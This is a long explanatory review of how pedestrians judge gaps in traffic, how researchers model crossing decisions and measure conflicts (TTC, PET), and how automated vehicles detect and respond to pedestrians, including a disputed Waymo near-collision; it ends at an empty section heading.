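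Petzoldt tested another possibility, that people do try to judge time but get it wrong. In the first of two experiments, students watched 3 s clips of a car approaching at 30 or 50 km/h, after which the screen went blank. In one task they said whether they would have crossed at that moment, and in the other they pressed a key when they thought the car would have arrived. The 48 students in the analysis accepted gaps of 3.57 s on average at 30 km/h and 2.98 s at 50 km/h. They also judged the same gap to be longer when the car was faster. When Petzoldt replaced the real gaps with each student's own estimates, the accepted gaps were 3.80 s and 3.70 s, which did not differ significantly. The students wanted about the same amount of time at both speeds but misjudged how much they had. In the second experiment, which used film of a real car and included people aged 65 to 80, the same substitution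 made the effect of speed much smaller but did not remove it.

Tian and colleagues doubt that people estimate an arrival time at all, partly because a 2017 experiment by other researchers found that speed affected time estimates and crossing decisions differently. They argue that people sense looming as a threat and respond to it directly. Looming also accounts for the effect of vehicle size, which a pure distance rule does not. At the same speed and time gap, a motorcycle 0.8 m wide looms less than half as fast as a car 1.8 m wide. In tests with 136 children aged 6 to 17, participants perceived small vehicles as slower than larger ones even when the small ones were faster. Many of the field studies that Ye and colleagues review also found that people were less willing to cross in front of large vehicles.

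*Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) questions whether the speed effect is a bias. It simulates a pedestrian who has blurred vision and makes the choice with the best expected outcome. When the time gap is the same, this pedestrian is more cautious in front of slower cars, so the paper describes the behaviour as rational given the limits of human sight.

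For cars of similar size at steady speeds, all four explanations predict that people will cross at short time gaps more often when a car is going faster. The right remedy depends on the cause. If people misjudge the time, better information about when the car will arrive might help, but someone who has already made the best of poor eyesight needs the car to slow down.

### Children may not see the car approaching

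To judge a gap, a person must be able to see the car getting bigger. Psychologists tested this with 111 schoolchildren aged 6 to 11 and 27 adults, using simulated views of a car 5 s away, about the time the children would need to walk across a two-lane road. In each 0.2 s view, the car either grew or stayed the same size, and the participant said which. By adjusting the growth rate, the researchers found the slowest growth each person could reliably detect.

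When participants looked straight at a car whose image only grew, every age group could detect its approach even at speeds above normal urban limits. The task became much harder when the image also shifted sideways, as it does when people move their heads. Adults then needed the image to grow by 0.22 degrees per second, and children needed 0.34 to 0.36. According to the looming formula, an adult can therefore detect the approach of a car 1.725 m wide and 5 s away only up to about 40 mph (64 km/h), and a child only up to about 25 mph (40 km/h). Above these speeds, the car looks as if it is standing still. Free-flowing traffic outside the children's schools averaged 34 mph.

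Adults have a similar problem when they do not look directly at the car. When its image was shifting and 4 degrees off the centre of their vision, their average threshold was 0.35 degrees per second, which again corresponds to about 25 mph. So an adult who only glances up the road can miss a fast car in plain view.

Children at a real road usually look for longer than 0.2 s, and the vehicle's image grows more during a longer look. In a virtual two-way street, children aged 10 to 12 chose gaps in a way consistent with using tau, as adults did. The thresholds therefore probably describe a hurried glance better than a careful look. But children often glance hurriedly, so the thresholds are still a reason for vehicles to slow to about 20 mph near them, even when they appear to have looked.

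### Older people allow for only part of their slower walking

In *Elderly Pedestrians’ Visual Timing Strategies in a Simulated Street-Crossing Situation*, Cavallo, Lobjois and colleagues had 78 people cross a simulated one-way street 4.2 m wide, between two cars travelling at 40 or 60 km/h. Participants aged 20 to 30 took 4.06 s to cross on average, and those aged 70 to 80 took 4.56 s. The oldest group accepted gaps about 0.34 s longer than the youngest group did, which made up for roughly two thirds of their extra crossing time, though the difference in gaps was not statistically significant.

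The age groups had similar safety margins across both speeds combined, but they responded differently to faster cars. At 60 km/h, the older participants accepted gaps 0.72 s shorter than at 40 km/h, and their safety margins shrank by 0.76 s. The share of their crossings with a margin under 1.5 s, which the researchers counted as unsafe, rose by 26 percentage points. The young participants accepted about the same time gap at both speeds. Cavallo and colleagues think older people rely on distance because they see slow movement less well and need longer to process it while the gap is closing.

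The steady gaps of these young participants conflict with the results from Leeds and from Petzoldt's students, who were just as young. Time pressure may explain part of the difference. Lobjois and Cavallo report in *Age-related differences in street-crossing decisions* that all age groups chose shorter gaps at the higher speed when they had to decide quickly, but young people without a time limit chose the same gap regardless of speed. Theisen and colleagues told participants to answer as fast as possible. Speed may therefore affect young adults' choices most when they are in a hurry, although Cavallo's participants also had only a few seconds to decide.

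Studies disagree about how well older people compensate for walking more slowly. *The effects of aging on street-crossing behavior* found that they chose longer gaps and set off sooner than younger people, apparently to compensate. *Crossing roads safely* found that many people over 75 chose gaps that were too short for them. Ye and colleagues describe a video experiment in which older people made the same choices as younger ones and did not realise that this left them a smaller safety margin. Participants in the video studies did not have to walk, so they had no reminder of their own pace.

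### Accelerating and electric cars

Looming and tau both describe the car at one moment, so neither shows whether it is about to speed up. Suppose a car is 33 m away at 30 km/h, a time gap of 4 s. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², as a car might when pulling away from a junction, it arrives after 2.95 s. A pedestrian who needs 3.5 s to cross expects to finish half a second before the car arrives, but is still in the road when it does. An automated vehicle that speeds up near someone at the kerb shortens a gap that the person may already be relying on.

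People are poor at seeing acceleration. Experiments at the University of Mainz found that they tend to judge an accelerating car as if its speed were constant. The sound of a combustion engine corrected much of this error, since the engine gets louder and higher in pitch as the car accelerates. The sound of electric cars helped less, even when an artificial sound was added.

European rules require new electric cars to make such a sound at speeds up to 20 km/h, and US rules up to about 30 km/h. At higher speeds, most of the noise a pedestrian hears from any car comes from its tyres. Quieter engines therefore matter most at junctions and in car parks, where a pedestrian who is not looking might otherwise have heard the car. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine found that electric and hybrid cars in Great Britain hit pedestrians about twice as often per mile as petrol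 and diesel cars did between 2013 and 2017. Sound may be only part of the reason, because the two groups of cars can have different drivers and be driven in different places. The data also come from before the European rule.

### Turning a time gap into a probability

The simplest model of the crossing decision is a logistic curve. The probability that a person accepts a time gap T is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(T − α)/β))

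Here α is the gap that the person accepts half the time, and β sets how gradually the answer changes from no to yes around it. Petzoldt fitted such a curve to each student, and the average α gave the accepted gaps of 3.57 s and 2.98 s. The students varied enough that a vehicle that plans for the average pedestrian will misjudge many individuals. At 30 km/h the standard deviation of α was 0.90 s, so if α is normally distributed, one student in six had an α below about 2.7 s.

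A curve based only on time gap predicts the same chance of crossing in front of a slow car and a fast one, so researchers can add speed as a second term. In the Leeds data, each extra second of gap multiplied the odds of crossing by 3.5, and each extra 10 mph multiplied them by 2.9. An extra 10 mph therefore raised the odds as much as a gap about 0.86 s longer. These estimates come from young adults crossing one lane, with cars in a narrow range of speeds, and other sites need their own.

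Tian and colleagues replaced speed and time gap with looming alone. Their psychophysics-based model is still a logistic curve, but its only input is the logarithm of the looming rate at the moment when the first car has passed. Fitted to the average crossing shares, it is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = −9.161 − 2.036·ln(looming)

Halving the looming rate multiplies the odds of crossing by about four. Because looming depends on v·T² (speed times the square of the time gap), a 4 s gap in front of a car at 40 mph should feel like a 5.7 s gap in front of one at 20 mph.

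In the Leeds experiment, a car at 30 mph with a 4 s gap is 54 m away. The full formula, which includes the side of the car as seen from the kerb, gives a looming rate of 0.0108 radians per second. The logarithm of that rate is −4.53, so the right-hand side comes to 0.06 and P is 51%, against 48% observed. The same steps give 41% at 25 mph and 60% at 35 mph, against 45% and 59% observed. At 20 and 40 mph, just outside the range of the experiment, the predictions are 29% and 67%. The shortcut W/(v·T²) leaves out the side of the car and would make the predictions for the three tested speeds 7 to 10 points too high.

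This model fitted the individual decisions better than the one with separate terms for speed and time gap, and with one fewer parameter. It also fitted crossing shares that Lobjois and Cavallo had collected in France, although with different coefficients. The model is limited by its data, which cover only cars travelling at a steady speed in a single lane. Looming alone can mislead when a car brakes, because the car's image may keep growing while the driver is stopping. Tian, Wei and colleagues have since built a separate model for that case in *Interacting with Yielding Vehicles*. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) extends the approach to streams of cars and also predicts when people set off. Its predicted crossing shares were typically within about 5 percentage points of the observed ones.

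### Predicting when the person will step off

A logistic curve gives the chance that someone will cross but not when they will start, and a vehicle needs both predictions. Evidence-accumulation models, also called drift-diffusion models, provide both. They treat the decision as a running total of evidence that rises or falls, with random noise, while the person watches the car. The person starts to cross when the total reaches a threshold.

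In the version by Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, the total A changes according to

dA/dt = −αA + s(t) + noise

The term −αA makes old evidence fade (this α has nothing to do with the one in the logistic curve). The input s(t) is positive when the gap seems long enough and negative when it does not. For a car at steady speed, the gap as the pedestrian perceives it is a mixture of the true time gap and the distance turned into time at an assumed speed of 50 km/h:

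perceived gap = 0.25·T + 0.75·(D/13.9)

The two cars in the looming example are both 4 s away. The 20 mph car is 36 m away, and its perceived gap is 2.9 s. The 40 mph car is 72 m away, and its perceived gap is 4.9 s. Evidence for crossing builds up faster with the 40 mph car, so more people cross in front of it, and they start sooner. The weight of 0.75 on distance is uncertain, ranging from about 0.6 to 0.9, and depends on the other parameters.

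Pekkanen and colleagues fitted the model to 20 people wearing virtual-reality headsets, then tested it on 40 people in the Leeds simulator. For cars at steady speed, they adjusted only one parameter, which sets when a pedestrian treats the first car as having passed. The predicted average starting times were off by 0.18 s, although this figure depends partly on the value they filled in for people who never crossed. The model overstated the effect of distance at the 3 s gap, which the most people misjudged. Its predicted starting times also varied more than those of real people.

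Theisen and colleagues compared seven models of this family. Three derived their parameters from the car's speed and time gap, and the other four fitted separate parameters to each of the 21 combinations of speed and gap. The best of the four matched the data more closely than the best of the three, but it needed 105 parameters instead of 8. It also cannot predict decisions at speeds or gaps it was not fitted to, so a vehicle could not use it on the road. The 8-parameter model can make those predictions, but it generally overestimated how many people would cross, and it did not reproduce the finding that people decide to cross in front of a fast car more quickly than they decide to wait.

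The large model fitted best when it allowed for people leaning towards crossing before they had watched the car move. Theisen and colleagues suggest that people first form an impression from the distance, which they can see at a glance, and then correct it as they see how quickly the car is approaching. A rushed pedestrian may act on the first impression alone.

Their timing data also show that people decided fastest, in 0.8 to 1.0 s, when the car was 2 to 3 s away. When it was 5 to 6 s away, they took 1.2 to 1.5 s, a delay that could use up the whole safety margin.

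### Waiting, several lanes and rolling crossings

In most of these experiments, people face one car or one gap on a clear road. Studies that Ye and colleagues review found that people on real streets accept shorter gaps after a long wait, after more vehicles have passed, and after more failed attempts to cross. A logistic model can include waiting time, but the looming and evidence-accumulation models described above have no term for impatience. Wang and colleagues, whose simulated pedestrian does become impatient, list ten crossing behaviours that a model should reproduce, and they judge that the logistic and evidence-accumulation models reproduce three each.

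People can accept a shorter gap without taking more risk. In a simulated street, both younger and older people accepted shorter gaps when they chose the second opening in the traffic instead of the first, but their decisions were no riskier. They may have used the first opening to judge the traffic and then timed their start better.

The same caution applies to traffic islands. *Pedestrian Road Crossing at Uncontrolled Mid Block Locations*, a video study in Edinburgh, found that people leaving the island accepted much shorter gaps than people leaving the kerb. An island roughly halves the distance left to walk, so a shorter gap can leave the same safety margin. However, a person on an island may dangerously step out in front of an approaching vehicle at a gap that people at the kerb would usually reject.

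When no gap is long enough to cross the whole road, people often use a rolling gap. They walk into the near lane while the far lane is still occupied, expecting it to be clear when they get there. Suppose each lane takes 2.5 s to cross and the near lane is empty for the next 4 s. In the far lane, one car will pass in 2 s and another in 6 s. A pedestrian who starts now enters the far lane half a second after the first car has passed and leaves it a second before the next one arrives. A model that considers only the nearest car would classify this as accepting a dangerously short 2 s gap. The plan works only if everyone keeps their speed. If the first driver slows down and arrives a second late, the car reaches the crossing point half a second after the pedestrian enters the far lane.

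## Recognising and measuring a conflict

A crossing error becomes a conflict when the pedestrian and a vehicle will collide, or nearly collide, unless one of them changes speed or course. In a 2018 vocabulary for driving studies, the standards body ISO counts an event as a conflict if it was a crash, an encounter that needed evasive action to prevent a crash, or an encounter in which the two parties came unsafely close.

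Researchers study conflicts because crashes at any one junction are rare and crash records are imprecise. *Review and assessment of different perspectives of vehicle-pedestrian conflicts and crashes* (Sheykhfard, Haghighi and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison of crash records with in-vehicle camera recordings in Seoul. The two differed by 85 m in crash location, 9 km/h in vehicle speed and about 19 minutes in crash time.

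### One encounter, two measures

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb and walks at 1.0 m/s. A car 24 m away is approaching at 36 km/h (10 m/s) and will pass over the strip of road between 1.0 and 2.8 m from the kerb. The car will arrive in 2.4 s, which is the time gap, but the pedestrian needs 2.8 s to clear the strip. The safety margin is −0.4 s, so the two are on a collision course.

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until contact if both parties keep their present speed and direction. Here it is the car's distance from the crossing point divided by its speed:

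TTC at 0 s = 24 / 10 = 2.4 s

TTC at 1 s = 14 / 10 = 1.4 s

At 1 s, the pedestrian speeds up to 1.8 m/s and the driver brakes at 3.2 m/s². The pedestrian clears the strip at 2.0 s, and the car reaches the crossing point at 3.1 s, travelling at 12 km/h. Once the pedestrian speeds up, the two are no longer on a collision course, so TTC can't be calculated. Researchers usually report the lowest TTC, which here is 1.4 s.

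Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one party leaving the shared point and the other reaching it:

PET = 3.1 − 2.0 = 1.1 s

The PET equals the safety margin plus the time gained when the pedestrian and driver react. The pedestrian started with a margin of −0.4 s, gained 0.8 s by hurrying and another 0.7 s from the driver's braking, giving a PET of 1.1 s. Without the braking, the PET would have been 0.4 s. TTC measures how urgent the situation became before anyone reacted, while PET measures how much time was left afterwards.

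Time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) can give different results for the same encounter. A pedestrian who correctly judges that they will clear a car's path with half a second to spare is never on a collision course, so the encounter has a low PET and no TTC. If a car stops just short of someone, the TTC may be very low, but there is no PET because the car never reaches the point where their paths cross.

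In *Video-Based Analysis of Pedestrian Behaviour in Contrasting Greek Urban Environments*, Roussou, Ziakopoulos and colleagues filmed people crossing away from marked crossings and found that post-encroachment time (PET) and time to collision (TTC) gave different results. In Athens, 11 of 22 crossings had a PET under 1 s, but only 6 had a TTC under 3 s. In Rethymno, a tourist town on Crete, 5 of 18 crossings had a PET under 1 s and none had a TTC under 5 s, so a study that measured only TTC would have found no close encounters there. The samples are small, and the team did not check the tracking software's accuracy on this footage, so some of the very short PETs may be errors.

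### Thresholds

Researchers disagree on how low a value has to be before an encounter counts as a conflict. *What factors influence driver behaviour characteristics when pedestrians cross the road?* (Varotto, Srinivasan Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied drivers in cars fitted with cameras. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (Elayan and Kontar, 2025) compared automated and human-driven cars at junctions in Washington, D.C. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how pedestrians try to avoid a collision. The thresholds in these papers and in the Greek study are as follows.

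| Study | Threshold | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Varotto and colleagues | TTC under 2 s | Selecting encounters to analyse |
| Varotto and colleagues | TTC under 1.5 s | Safety-critical encounter |
| Varotto and colleagues | Braking of about 6.5 to 7.5 m/s² | Sign of a crash or near-crash |
| Roussou and colleagues | TTC under 5 s and under 3 s | Two levels of severity |
| Roussou and colleagues | PET under 1 s and under 0.5 s | Two levels of severity |
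| Elayan and Kontar | TTC of 3 s or less, or PET of 5 s or less | Encounter that misses the safety target |
| Pu and colleagues | TTC under 5 s for at least 1 s | Selecting encounters to analyse |

The thresholds differ partly because a researcher who needs hundreds of cases to train a model will set a looser one than a researcher looking for near-crashes.

Whether a driver with a given TTC can stop in time also depends on speed. With a response time of 1.5 s and hard braking on a dry road, a driver with a TTC of 2.5 s can stop in time from 30 km/h but not from 70 km/h.

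If an automated vehicle responds a second sooner than a human driver, it can still stop when the TTC is a second shorter. Elayan and Kontar warn that the usual thresholds were set for human drivers, so an automated vehicle may operate safely at values that look dangerous. The pedestrian has no extra time, though, and may still be frightened into running or turning back. When comparing the two kinds of vehicle, it is therefore safer to report the whole range of values than just to count those below one threshold.

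### Who started it and who had to respond

TTC and PET measure how close an encounter came to a collision, but not how it arose. In *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe a classification of how conflicts arise, developed at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. It records the two parties, the general type of conflict, each party's exact movements and role, and the contributing factors.

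The initiator is the party who first does something surprising that the other party, the responder, must act on to avoid a conflict. An action is surprising if it departs from what an observer with a good model of the traffic would expect, whatever the people involved felt. The roles are separate from legal fault. If a driver brakes suddenly for a child and a tailgating car hits the braking car from behind, the braking driver initiated that conflict, although the law would usually blame the tailgating driver.

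For example, a pedestrian reading a message might walk into the road 3 s ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h while the driver is looking at a navigation screen. The pedestrian, whose inattention created the conflict, is the initiator, and the driver is the responder. The car is 41.7 m away. A driver with a response time of 1.5 s would stop after 34.6 m, about 7 m short of the pedestrian. If looking at the screen delays the response by a second, to 2.5 s, the car is still travelling at 35 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian's path. Inattention by both people is a contributing factor, because the collision would not have happened if either had been paying attention.

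The roles are reversed when a driver turns across a crosswalk while the pedestrian has the walk signal. The driver is then the initiator, and a pedestrian looking at a phone is a responder who fails to respond. In US urban crashes with people crossing the road, Kusano and colleagues found that police records listed the driver as having failed to yield in 26% of minor crashes, 14% of serious ones and 10% of fatal ones. The percentage may be lower for fatal crashes partly because their records rely on drivers' accounts.

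The classification's main weakness is that it depends on what counts as surprising. If a child is standing between parked cars outside a school, a careful observer would expect a dash into the road, and a vehicle that kept its speed would arguably be the surprising one. A developer whose model assigns too low a probability to such dashes will conclude that its vehicle was the responder in almost every conflict.

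### What drivers do when someone crosses

Naturalistic driving studies record ordinary people driving their own cars for months. The European project UDRIVE did this in France and the United Kingdom from 2015 to 2017, and 89 of its drivers covered about 401,000 km. A camera system flagged each moment when the estimated TTC to a pedestrian fell below 2 s, without warning the driver. From these events, Varotto and colleagues selected 69 in which the car was going straight towards someone crossing ahead.

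Most of these encounters were mild. The median speed at the start was 20 km/h, and most drivers were already slowing down. In the median encounter, the driver braked at no more than 1.5 m/s², well short of an emergency stop. Even so, in 70% of encounters the car came within 1.5 s of the crossing point.

That share probably overstates the danger. Varotto and colleagues divided the car's distance from the crossing point by its speed, without checking whether the pedestrian would still be there when the car arrived. In the worked example above, this figure falls to 0.8 s by the time the pedestrian clears the strip, although the TTC never falls below 1.4 s. Many of the low values may come from drivers who rolled slowly towards someone who was already leaving their path.

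Drivers responded less when they did not expect anyone to cross. In 12 encounters the driver had a green light, either because the pedestrian crossed on red or because the signals let both go at once. These drivers braked a little over half as hard as others in similar conditions, and their shortest time to the crossing point was 0.4 s lower. Drivers braked about 1.7 times as hard for children, teenagers and older people, but there were only seven such pedestrians.

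Drivers also braked about 1.8 times as hard when the pedestrian glanced at the car. The effect of the glance is doubtful, though, because drivers braked almost as hard for pedestrians whose gaze the researchers could not make out on the video. Varotto and colleagues suggest that a glance makes the intention to cross clearer. If so, drivers would respond least to pedestrians who fail to look, although those pedestrians need the strongest response.

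In 68 of the 69 UDRIVE encounters the driver had looked towards the pedestrian, so the data provide little evidence about driver inattention. The one driver who had not looked braked hardest, at 6.5 m/s². Earlier on-road studies that Varotto and colleagues review found that most drivers in near-crashes with pedestrians were inattentive or busy with something other than driving. Both findings can be true if attentive drivers resolve most encounters early and many of the encounters that become near-crashes involve inattentive drivers. In a simulator study from the same review, drivers with a more demanding mental task drove more slowly but were closer to the pedestrian when they braked.

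### Turning vehicles and roads with several lanes

One of the on-road studies in that review found that potential conflicts were more common when the driver was turning. Turning drivers have to watch for gaps in oncoming traffic as well as for people on the crosswalk. But cars turn slowly, so these conflicts are seldom fatal. Kusano and colleagues found that in 68% of fatal urban crashes between a passenger vehicle and a pedestrian, the vehicle was going straight while the person crossed its path. In 4%, the vehicle was turning left across the path of someone walking parallel to its original direction.

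Turning also makes TTC harder to calculate. The usual formula assumes that both parties move in straight lines, but a car starting a left turn is still pointing across the junction, away from the crosswalk it will soon reach, so the formula may show no collision course until late in the turn. Pu and colleagues instead fit an arc through the car's last three positions and a curve through the pedestrian's, then calculate how long the car will take to reach the point where the two paths meet.

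A common danger on roads with several lanes is what US crash coders call a multiple threat. A driver in the near lane slows to let someone cross, or for another reason, such as turning right. The pedestrian takes this as a signal to go. The slowing car prevents the pedestrian and a second driver, coming up in the next lane in the same direction, from seeing each other.

Kusano and colleagues found this pattern in ten near-crashes, 24% of those they classified. They watched video of 57 near-crashes that began when a pedestrian crossed unexpectedly, all from SHRP-2, a US naturalistic study of more than 3,000 cars that covered almost 50 million miles. Limited visibility contributed to 26 of the classified near-crashes, and in 19 of these something blocked the view.

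### The pedestrian's last-second action

A pedestrian who notices the danger late can run, freeze or step back. The response that works depends on where the person is standing and can change within a second. At 1 s in the worked example, the pedestrian has just reached the edge of the car's path, and the car is 1.4 s away. The pedestrian can easily step back. Freezing would leave them out of the car's path but dangerously close to its side. To run clear, they would have to cover 1.8 m in 1.4 s, an average of 1.3 m/s.

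Half a second later, a pedestrian who has kept walking is 0.5 m inside the car's path with 0.9 s left. Stopping now leads to a collision unless the driver brakes. The pedestrian would have to average 1.4 m/s to run clear, and would have to stop and reverse direction to step back.

To study such actions, researchers need an exact record of their order and timing. For *Validating a methodology for understanding pedestrian–vehicle interactions*, Madigan, Lee and Merat (2021) had observers code 50 encounters at a junction in Leeds, once from the street and once from video. The codes included slowing, speeding up, stopping at the kerb, and stepping into the road and stopping. Video gave a better record of sequence and timing because coders could replay it slowly, while observers on the street were better placed to notice subtle signals between pedestrian and driver.

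Pu and colleagues used 250,000 short traffic scenes from six US cities, recorded by a car with visible laser sensors and cameras. They found 411 critical encounters between a pedestrian and the recording car, which they treated as automated, and 2,404 between a pedestrian and another car. They trained a simulated pedestrian on each set, rewarding it for moving as the real pedestrians had.

The simulated pedestrians reacted sooner to the sensor car, walked more slowly in front of it, gave way to it more often and had fewer conflicts with it. This may reflect how people respond to a car that looks unusual, regardless of how it drives. The simulated cars followed their recorded paths whatever the pedestrian did, so the conflict rates don't account for how a real car would respond to the pedestrian. Walking more slowly may show caution, but it also keeps a person in the car's path for longer.

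### How well conflicts predict crashes

Counting conflicts is useful only if they arise in much the same way as crashes. Kusano and colleagues found that the SHRP-2 near-crashes broadly matched police crash records, except that multiple threats made up 24% of the near-crashes but only about 1% of the crashes, whether minor, serious or fatal.

There are two likely explanations. Police reports may leave out the car that had stopped in the next lane, since it hit nobody. Or multiple threats may often end in a near-crash rather than a crash, because the second driver sees the first car slowing and is already alert. Kusano and colleagues leave the question open. The first explanation would mean that crash records understate a common danger, and the second that near-crash counts overstate it. The 24% is also imprecise because it comes from only about 41 events.

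The mix of crash types changes with severity. Among crashes that the pedestrian initiated, 30% of the minor ones involved a pedestrian running into the road in plain view, compared with 14% of the fatal ones. A near-crash count that matches minor crashes well could therefore predict deaths poorly. UDRIVE's 69 encounters also all happened in daylight, because its camera system needed good light, whereas most US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

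Some researchers estimate crashes from conflicts by fitting a statistical distribution to the shortest PETs at a site and extending it to zero, the point at which a conflict becomes a crash. This method assumes that crashes are the extreme end of ordinary encounters, which is plausible at a busy junction in the daytime but much less so when a drunk person crosses an unlit main road at night. Conflict data are therefore more reliable for comparing two kinds of vehicle at the same place and time than for predicting how many people will die.

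### Automated and human-driven cars at the same crosswalks

Elayan and Kontar made such a comparison using a US government dataset from 12 overhead cameras, which tracked every road user at four junctions with traffic lights in Washington, D.C. The dataset contains 28 tracks of automated cars, all turning left, and 14 of these cover all four junctions. The human-driven cars in the comparison were also turning left.

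The automated cars generally had longer times to collision (TTCs) with pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders. They began slowing earlier and braked smoothly through the turn, while human drivers braked harder and often near the crosswalk. Brief periods with a TTC under 3 s were more common for the automated cars, while human drivers had longer ones.

The pattern reversed after the person had passed. The automated cars had more encounters per vehicle with a PET under 5 s, which suggests that they passed more closely behind people. A PET of 5 s is not alarming, since a person walks about 7 m in that time, but a much shorter one leaves little room if the person turns back for something they dropped or a child is following a few steps behind.

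*Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports a close clearance of this kind. A pedestrian in San Francisco said that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. A Waymo manager told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

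Elayan and Kontar also found 15 cases in which an automated car entered a crosswalk while someone was still moving through it. Human drivers did this more times, but there were many more human-driven cars, so the totals alone do not show which kind of car was more likely to do it on a given turn.

Elayan and Kontar defined hesitation as walking forward, slowing down and then speeding up again with a turning car within 15 m. Pedestrians hesitated 14 times with human-driven cars and 9 times with automated ones, and 9 is high given how few of the cars were automated. Elayan and Kontar suggest that the automated cars' smooth approach made it harder for pedestrians to see that they were yielding, whereas human drivers braked more noticeably near the stop line. This explanation is plausible, but 9 cases are too few to establish it.

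### A disputed near-collision in San Francisco

It is easier to establish that a car hit a pedestrian than that it nearly did. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026) reports that a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica in January 2026. On 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. According to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler* (Maxwell, 2026), Fisher saw a Waymo pull away from a stop sign as she stumbled. He pushed her stroller between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. Fisher said that his daughter "could have very easily been killed". Waymo said that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before he moved the stroller.

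According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the car "narrowly avoided hitting a toddler". Anyone who counts incidents from such databases will include this one as a near-collision, although the two sides disagree about the order of events.

The fact that the car stopped 13 feet from the child does not establish whether this was a conflict, because it does not show how fast the car was going or how hard it braked. PET does not apply, since the car never reached the child. TTC helps only a little. Suppose the car had reached 10 km/h and was heading straight for her. If it braked gently, at 2 m/s², it started braking 5.9 m away, with a TTC of 2.1 s. If it braked hard, at 7 m/s², it started braking 4.5 m away, with a TTC of 1.6 s. Both versions would count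 as conflicts with a threshold of 3 s, only the hard braking with a threshold of 2 s, and neither with a threshold of 1.5 s.

A record of the car's speed and braking would be more useful. Gentle braking that began as the child fell would support Waymo's claim that the car operated safely. Hard braking would suggest that it had recognised the danger late or had not planned to stop.

The most important thing to measure is whether the car began braking before or after Fisher moved the stroller. If the car was already braking to a stop, his action did not cause it to stop. If it began braking afterwards, engineers could replay the encounter in simulation without the stroller to see whether the software would have stopped for the child alone. This would answer Fisher's central question of whether the car would have hit her if he had done nothing.

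The car's position when it set off would show who initiated the conflict. If the child was already on a crosswalk that the car was about to enter, setting off was the surprising action. If the car had planned to stop before the crosswalk anyway, it did not have to change its plan because of her fall. Toddlers fall often, so a vehicle should allow for it. Waymo controls the car's recordings, which should contain all of these measurements.

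## Predicting that a pedestrian will step out

A vehicle that predicts a crossing error can already be slowing down when the pedestrian leaves the kerb. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) concludes from human drivers' stopping times that the prediction has to come two to four seconds ahead. An automated vehicle may respond sooner than a human driver, but it brakes no harder, so it still benefits from early warning.

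### From sensors to a plan

An automated vehicle's software repeats the following steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect objects near the road, and a trained model classifies each one as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a vehicle or something unknown. A tracker links detections of the same person over time to get their path, speed and direction. A prediction model then estimates whether the person will cross, or forecasts several possible paths with a probability for each. The planner uses this prediction to choose the vehicle's speed and steering. For example, the planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) uses 5 s forecasts of the surrounding road users' paths to plan a 5 s path for the vehicle.

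Suppose a vehicle predicts a 95% chance that a woman at the kerb will wait, a 4% chance that she will walk out and a 1% chance that she will run out. A planner that acted only on the most likely path would not slow down for her. If the designer counts a collision as 1,000 times as bad as a needless gentle slowdown, the vehicle should slow whenever that would cut the chance of a collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. The planner therefore needs accurate estimates of small probabilities, which are the hardest to learn from data.

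Tracking also adds a delay. If each measured position is off by up to 5 cm and the sensor measures ten times a second, the speed calculated from two successive positions can be wrong by up to 1 m/s, which is most of an ordinary walking speed. Trackers reduce such errors by averaging over several measurements, so they detect a sudden run or stop a little late.

Prediction also takes time. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) presents a crossing-prediction model that needs 0.53 s of video and about 0.2 s of computing on a consumer graphics card, not counting detection and tracking. For a pedestrian who has just come into view, the total is about 0.73 s, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 10 m. A faster computer would shorten the computing time but not the 0.53 s of video.

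### People in the dark, and children

Cameras are much worse at picking out people at night. In *TriLICT* (2026), Zhang, Sier and colleagues trained networks to outline cars and pedestrians in images. In their very dark night scenes, a camera-only network's outlines of pedestrians overlapped the true ones by 49.0%. Adding lidar raised this to 74.3%, while in daylight it made almost no difference to the overall score. Lidar supplies its own light, and in *MR-LiDAR* (2026) the number of laser points on unobstructed cars typically differed by less than 4% between day and night, though pedestrians are smaller targets.

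AEB in human-driven cars can be uneven at detecting pedestrians at night. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests at 25 mph (40 km/h) in which a dummy crossed in front of three 2023 models. A Subaru Forester avoided it in every run but one, while a Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The CR-V and CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, which help human drivers recognise a walking person. Newer systems are better. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in tests by the motoring organisation AAA, pedestrian AEB avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, compared with none in 2019.

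Detectors also miss children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images and found a gap of about 20% between the shares of children and adults they missed. The gap between men and women was 1.19% overall, but it grew at night, when the detectors missed more women. These detectors are now old, so the exact figures are of historical interest. Children's smaller size remains a disadvantage, though. If a detector needs a person to be 50 pixels tall in the image and recognises a 1.7 m adult at 60 m, it recognises a 1.1 m child only at 39 m. A car at 50 km/h covers the 21 m difference in 1.5 s.

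### Which cues reveal a crossing

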